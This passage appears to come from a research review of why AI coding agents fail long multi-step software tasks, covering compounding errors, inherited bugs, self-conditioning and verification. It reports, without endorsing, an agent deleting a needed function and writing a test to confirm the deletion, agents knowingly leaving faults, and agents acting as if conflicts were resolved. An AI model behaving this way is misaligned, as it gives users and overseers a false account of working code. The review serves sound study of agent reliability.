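Agents usually do not see that their earlier code needs revision, even when they return to it. In *FEATUREARC*, 52.8% to 57.7% of the files that agents changed in later stages were ones they had changed before, a share similar to that in the developers' own versions. But the agents usually built on the errors in those files without noticing them.

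Agents sometimes know about a problem and leave it, as in about a quarter of the failed steps in *Multi-step SWE*, where the agent identified a fault in its final report. The growth of complex functions in *SlopCodeBench* is harder to classify, because an agent may not notice that a function has become too long, or may notice and add another branch anyway.

Agents also revise badly even when they know what to do. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can remove obsolete code. Each of its 200 tasks puts old, deleted code back into a current Python project, where it makes tests fail. The agent then has to remove it. GPT-6 Astra did best of seven models, deleting 76.2% of the obsolete lines on average, but it got all the tests to pass in only 23% of the tasks. In one failure, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the project still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that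 the function was gone.

On a subset of 40 tasks, Yuan and colleagues asked three models to repair the project without mentioning cleanup. GPT-6.1 Sol deleted 37.2% of the obsolete lines, down from 69.5% when the request mentioned cleanup, but solved just as many tasks. Agents may leave unnecessary code when nobody asks them to remove it. However, the tasks are somewhat artificial, since real projects seldom acquire obsolete code all at once.

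Agents' failure to see what needs revision is clearer with program speed, which they can measure directly. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make working programs faster without changing their behaviour. In 41.2% of 1,080 runs, the program still behaved correctly but showed no verified speedup, and in nearly half of those runs it became slower. In a separate experiment, giving agents measured running times over several rounds raised their success rate from 16% to 40%.

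Tests from earlier requests could give similar feedback on correctness, and Pan and colleagues recommend running them after every change an agent makes. They did not try this, because their agents never saw the hidden tests. It also would not catch a fault like the one in the scheduling library, which passed every test until the code around it changed.

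## Why long tasks fail: compounding errors, planning or checking

An agent that fails a long task may have planned badly. It may also have planned well but made one mistake among many steps, or written faulty code early on and never checked it. A low success rate isn't enough to tell which of these happened, because each makes success rarer as tasks get longer.

### What four separate repairs predict

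Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that has to make four independent repairs. It succeeds at each repair 80% of the time when attempting it separately, so its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The agent fails most of these tasks even though they require almost no planning.

Now suppose that the agent completes the whole task only 10% of the time. Compounding alone no longer explains the result. Peng and colleagues measure the gap with the horizon residual:

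$$\Gamma_H=\ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}},\qquad P_{\text{expected}}=\prod_i q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the agent's chance of passing stage $i$ when the earlier stages are correct. In the example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero would mean that the agent succeeds on the whole task as often as predicted. A negative residual would mean that it does better, perhaps because it can go back and repair an earlier stage.

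The prediction assumes that every stage is necessary and that the stages form a single path. The agent also needs the same tools, information and budget in both tests, because naming the faulty file in a separate test removes part of the work. The result of each stage must also match the starting point of the next. An agent might solve the first stage in a valid way but produce code that differs from the reference code used to start the second. If agents can retry or recover, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating the retries and recoveries instead of multiplying success rates.

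Averaging repair success rates across tasks can also give the wrong prediction. Suppose the agent makes every repair in half of the tasks and 60% of the repairs in the other half. Its average is still 80%, but it completes all four repairs in about 56% of tasks, not the 41% that the average would predict. Researchers therefore have to calculate the prediction for each task before averaging. They also need many runs, because even with 50 independent trials of each repair and 50 of the whole task, a residual of 1.41 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.3.

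Even a precise residual doesn't identify what caused the shortfall. The agent may have forgotten the goal, damaged shared code in an early repair, failed to check its work or been distracted by a long transcript. Splitting the residual by stage shows where the shortfall appears, but the cause may be earlier. For example, most of the shortfall may appear in the third repair because of damage done in the first. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing, such as the starting code or the transcript, and run the task again.

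### Starting from correct code or from the agent's own

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, with three bugs in nearly every chain. Agents attempted each bug twice, once from code that contained the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs and once from code that contained their own attempted fixes. They fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when starting from their own, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context.

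The gap grew along the chain. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed by two of the models:

| Model and starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, developers' earlier fixes | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5, its own earlier fixes | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, developers' earlier fixes | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, its own earlier fixes | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

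The later bugs were evidently no harder in themselves than the earlier ones. The agent also began a new conversation for each bug, so the mistakes that caused the decline were in the code, not in the old transcript.

With the simplest way of managing context, agents working on their own code failed 663 attempts at second and third bugs. In 318 of these attempts (48%), the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 failures to the chain, but some must be due to chance, because agents often get a different result when they repeat an attempt. The steady decline in the table is better evidence of the chain's effect.

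When Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to a single shared file, the earlier fix had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In the MONAI project, for example, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later test then failed even though the agent had made the right change for the later bug. The agent isn't always to blame, since Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier reports.

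Their results also give a rough estimate of the horizon residual. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains on average when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they worked on their own code. The residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16, which is surprisingly small given how much worse agents did on individual bugs.

The two results are compatible. If an agent has fixed every bug so far, its code is close to correct, so its chance of finishing the chain hardly changes. Once an agent fails to fix a bug, it seldom fixes later ones. On their own code, agents fixed the third bug in about 22% of chains, and in most of those they had also fixed the first two. Ordinary compounding therefore accounts for most of the incomplete chains, while inherited errors explain why agents achieve so little after their first failure. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that the disadvantage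 of starting from an agent's own code disappeared when that code passed all its tests.

This estimate covers short chains that Jin and colleagues selected as solvable. They kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code. Compounding might explain less of the failure in longer chains, where small omissions have more time to cause problems.

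### Milestones alone and in sequence

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with larger pieces of work. It divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent development goal. Models scored over 80% on separate milestones that started from the projects' real code. When agents worked through the milestones in one continuously changing codebase, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

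It would be a mistake to treat 80% as the predicted success rate and 38% as the observed one, because neither is a success rate. For each milestone, the score combines two quantities:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{N_{\text{required}}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{N_{\text{fixed}}+1}{N_{\text{fixed}}+N_{\text{broken}}+1}$$

$$\text{score}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

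$N_{\text{required}}$ is the number of tests the agent should make pass, $N_{\text{fixed}}$ is the number of those it does make pass, and $N_{\text{broken}}$ is the number of previously passing tests that now fail. A milestone has on average about 17 required tests and 6,218 that should keep passing. An agent that makes all 17 pass but breaks 100 of the others (1.6%) has 100% recall but only 15% precision, which gives it a score of 26%.

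The scores are also averages over milestones, whereas calculating a horizon residual requires the chance of completing all of them. To predict that chance, researchers would have to measure success on each milestone separately and combine the results along each chain of dependencies. The drop from 80% to 38% is still good evidence that the starting code matters. Under the stricter standard of passing every test, no agent completed more than 13.37% of the milestones in continuous work.

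As the projects went on, recall kept growing almost in proportion to the work done, while precision levelled off. Agents could still add new features but broke more and more of the old ones. Deng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 trace the regressions in Opus 4.6's runs to their causes. About 57% came from faulty logic in the right place, and the rest from omissions or unnecessary changes. Jin and colleagues found mostly omissions, but they had no separate category for faulty logic.

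Agents that kept editing the same files without running tests scored worst, and those that tested a moderate amount scored best. This correlation doesn't show that testing habits caused the difference, because agents that are already in trouble also tend to edit the same files repeatedly.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. The models were given a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, receiving "apple" and then "chair" takes the total from 0 to 12 and then to 7.

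Most of the models nearly always got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate doesn't explain.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so the length of the text wasn't the problem. The more errors the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues the pattern of its own errors.

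Reasoning models didn't show self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for correct answers rather than likely continuations. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh because the history no longer contained their earlier reasoning. Removing earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Prompting those models to check their answers didn't eliminate it.

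Written reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in one response. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it. With written reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The task is much simpler than engineering. It has one correct plan, and an error affects only the transcript, where a reasoning model can ignore it. In ChainSWE, a wrong edit stayed in the code after the conversation ended, and the agent then had to build on it.

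### What researchers find in failed runs

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of failure by comparing the logs of 16,758 coding runs by seven models with the developers' own fixes. On SWE-bench Verified with two of the scaffolds, the five more capable models edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs but submitted incorrect code. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, they more often failed at an earlier stage because they didn't open the right files or functions.

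Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 SWE-bench failures in which the agent had edited the right functions:

| What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Repeated edits to the right file, none of which survived | 29.1% |
| A partly correct edit that the agent later overwrote or damaged | 10.6% |
| Wrong logic in the right place | 33.0% |
| Edits to the wrong function in the right file | 17.6% |
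| An incomplete fix or a missed special case | 7.9% |
| The agent understood the problem but made no edit | 1.8% |

The researchers call the first two patterns coherence collapse. In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the developers' fix and then destroyed it. When the researchers submitted the saved versions, all five passed. This shows that agents do lose correct fixes, but five runs are only about 0.5% of the 914, and an agent would need a reliable way to recognise which version to keep. A second method, which used agreement between parallel runs as the guide, raised GPT-5's success rate by 3.0 points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

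Coherence collapse and wrong logic are also hard to tell apart. Kim and colleagues separated them partly by how much an edit's text overlapped with the developers' fix. An agent that makes three edits and keeps none of them may never have understood the bug.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. Most of the runs were terminal tasks, and the rest were bug fixes and scientific analyses. After making a mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake.

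A language model sorted 6,967 mistakes into types. Invalid actions were the most common, but they mostly followed from an earlier error, while reasoning and planning errors usually started the failure. Two models that did this sorting agreed fairly well on broad types but poorly on exact ones. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Some of that difference could arise because many steps in a hard task go wrong for the same reason.

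Detecting a mistake and recovering from it were different problems. Agents fixing bugs often missed their own mistakes but recovered because error messages and other feedback exposed them. Agents working in a terminal more often noticed the mistake but stayed stuck.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, emphasize planning more. They lengthened tasks in controlled steps and collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. As the tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the main types of failure.

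This is limited evidence about engineering, because none of the tasks involved working on a large codebase, and a single badly chosen action could count as a planning error. One run can also fall into several categories, as when an agent plans badly because it forgot a constraint. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assign the categories and checked its labels against human ones on 40 runs.

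An agent may also notice a problem and not fix it. *Strained Coherence* (2026) defines a pattern in which a coding agent states a conflict, such as a tool result that contradicts its plan, and then acts as if it had resolved the conflict. The agent in Zou and colleagues' study that recorded its missed targets and then stopped seems to fit this pattern.

### Returning to an earlier state

If mistakes in the code and the transcript hold an agent back, undoing both should help. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a series of related requirements. Their scaffold saves the conversation and the project files at every step. An agent that decides it is stuck does the following:

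1. It chooses an earlier point from a list of what happened at each step.
2. It writes a note about what it tried and what it learned.
3. The scaffold restores the files and the conversation from that point and adds the note.
4. The agent continues from there.

Rewinding had the highest final success rate with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, compared with continuing from the current state, restarting from scratch with notes, and having a safety model review each action. Agents that continued, which had solved 62.2% and 33.7% of the tasks in an earlier comparison, were the first to stop improving. Restarting with notes did better than continuing but worse than rewinding, presumably because it also threw away good work.

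The experiment shows that some agents fail because they can't get out of a bad state. The scaffold restored both the files and the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the problem was in the files or the conversation. The agents also had unusually good feedback. After each submission, a hidden checker identified the first requirement they had missed, so they didn't have to discover their failures themselves. Zhuang and colleagues restore only files in the project folder, so changes to outside services remain.

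### How these causes fit the four claims

LeCun's formula describes one part of the decoding claim, that errors compound, and this explains most of the incomplete chains in ChainSWE. But errors compound for anyone who makes occasional mistakes and doesn't repair them, however they write. The other part of the claim, that models are stuck with early mistakes because they cannot delete, fits these failures poorly, since some of the agents in Kim and colleagues' study deleted correct code. Self-conditioning is closer to the claim, but reasoning models no longer showed it in the one controlled test.

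The computation claim fits the models that could add no more than six numbers without written reasoning. It explains much less well why agents that can reason for thousands of steps still submit faulty repairs, unless a single decision is too hard for them. None of these studies directly measured whether that was the case.

The agents in ChainSWE didn't prepare the code for later bugs, but they hadn't seen the reports of those bugs, so their omissions aren't a fair test of the lookahead claim. A fair test would have to reveal all the bug reports at the start.

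Undetected mistakes fit the claim about training data best, because finished code seldom shows how a programmer found an error. The link is plausible, but the models in these studies had usually learned from more than finished code, and no study tested it by changing the training data to see whether checking improved.

### Weak checks, limited context and short-term rewards

Weak verification could explain many of the same failures without invoking next-token prediction. A person with only incomplete tests would miss errors too. Checking a long run is also hard in itself. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and the best model found it in only 26.8% of software runs.

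A model with only 4 billion parameters got better at checking work after training on mistakes that people had marked. When it chose among several candidate runs, the success rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench and from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench. Part of these gains comes from having several attempts to choose from, but the model also chose better than the larger models did. Training can evidently improve checking without changing the model that does the work.

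Weak tests can also distort the measurements. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from tests written for the purpose and 32.4% of those from tests reused from old code changes. With errors that large, a small horizon residual would be weak evidence.

Limits on context are another possible cause. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can process at once, and the information a system keeps between sessions. A task can be demanding in any one of these ways but not the others. In SWE-Marathon, all 71 runs in which the scaffold condensed the transcript failed, while 8.9% of the others succeeded. Condensing may have removed important information, or the runs that grew long enough to need it may already have been failing.

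ChainSWE provides a more controlled comparison. Agents that kept their full transcript while fixing a bug lost 33% of their accuracy when they worked on their own code, while agents that summarised the transcript lost 40%. Summarising may therefore make the problem worse, but most of the loss occurred even when agents kept the full transcript.

Jin and colleagues also tested a simple kind of lasting memory by keeping the conversation from one bug to the next. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 36.5% to 36.9%, although GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. This result is weak evidence about better forms of memory, because a transcript of two earlier fixes is a poor substitute for the understanding an engineer builds up over months on a project.

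Training that rewards an agent only for passing the current bug's tests could cause both the omissions in ChainSWE and the early stopping in Multi-step SWE. Under such training, updating three more files earns no extra reward and risks breaking something. To test this explanation, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same bugs, rewarding one for the current fix alone and the other for later fixes as well. If the explanation is right, the second copy should leave fewer omissions in new projects.
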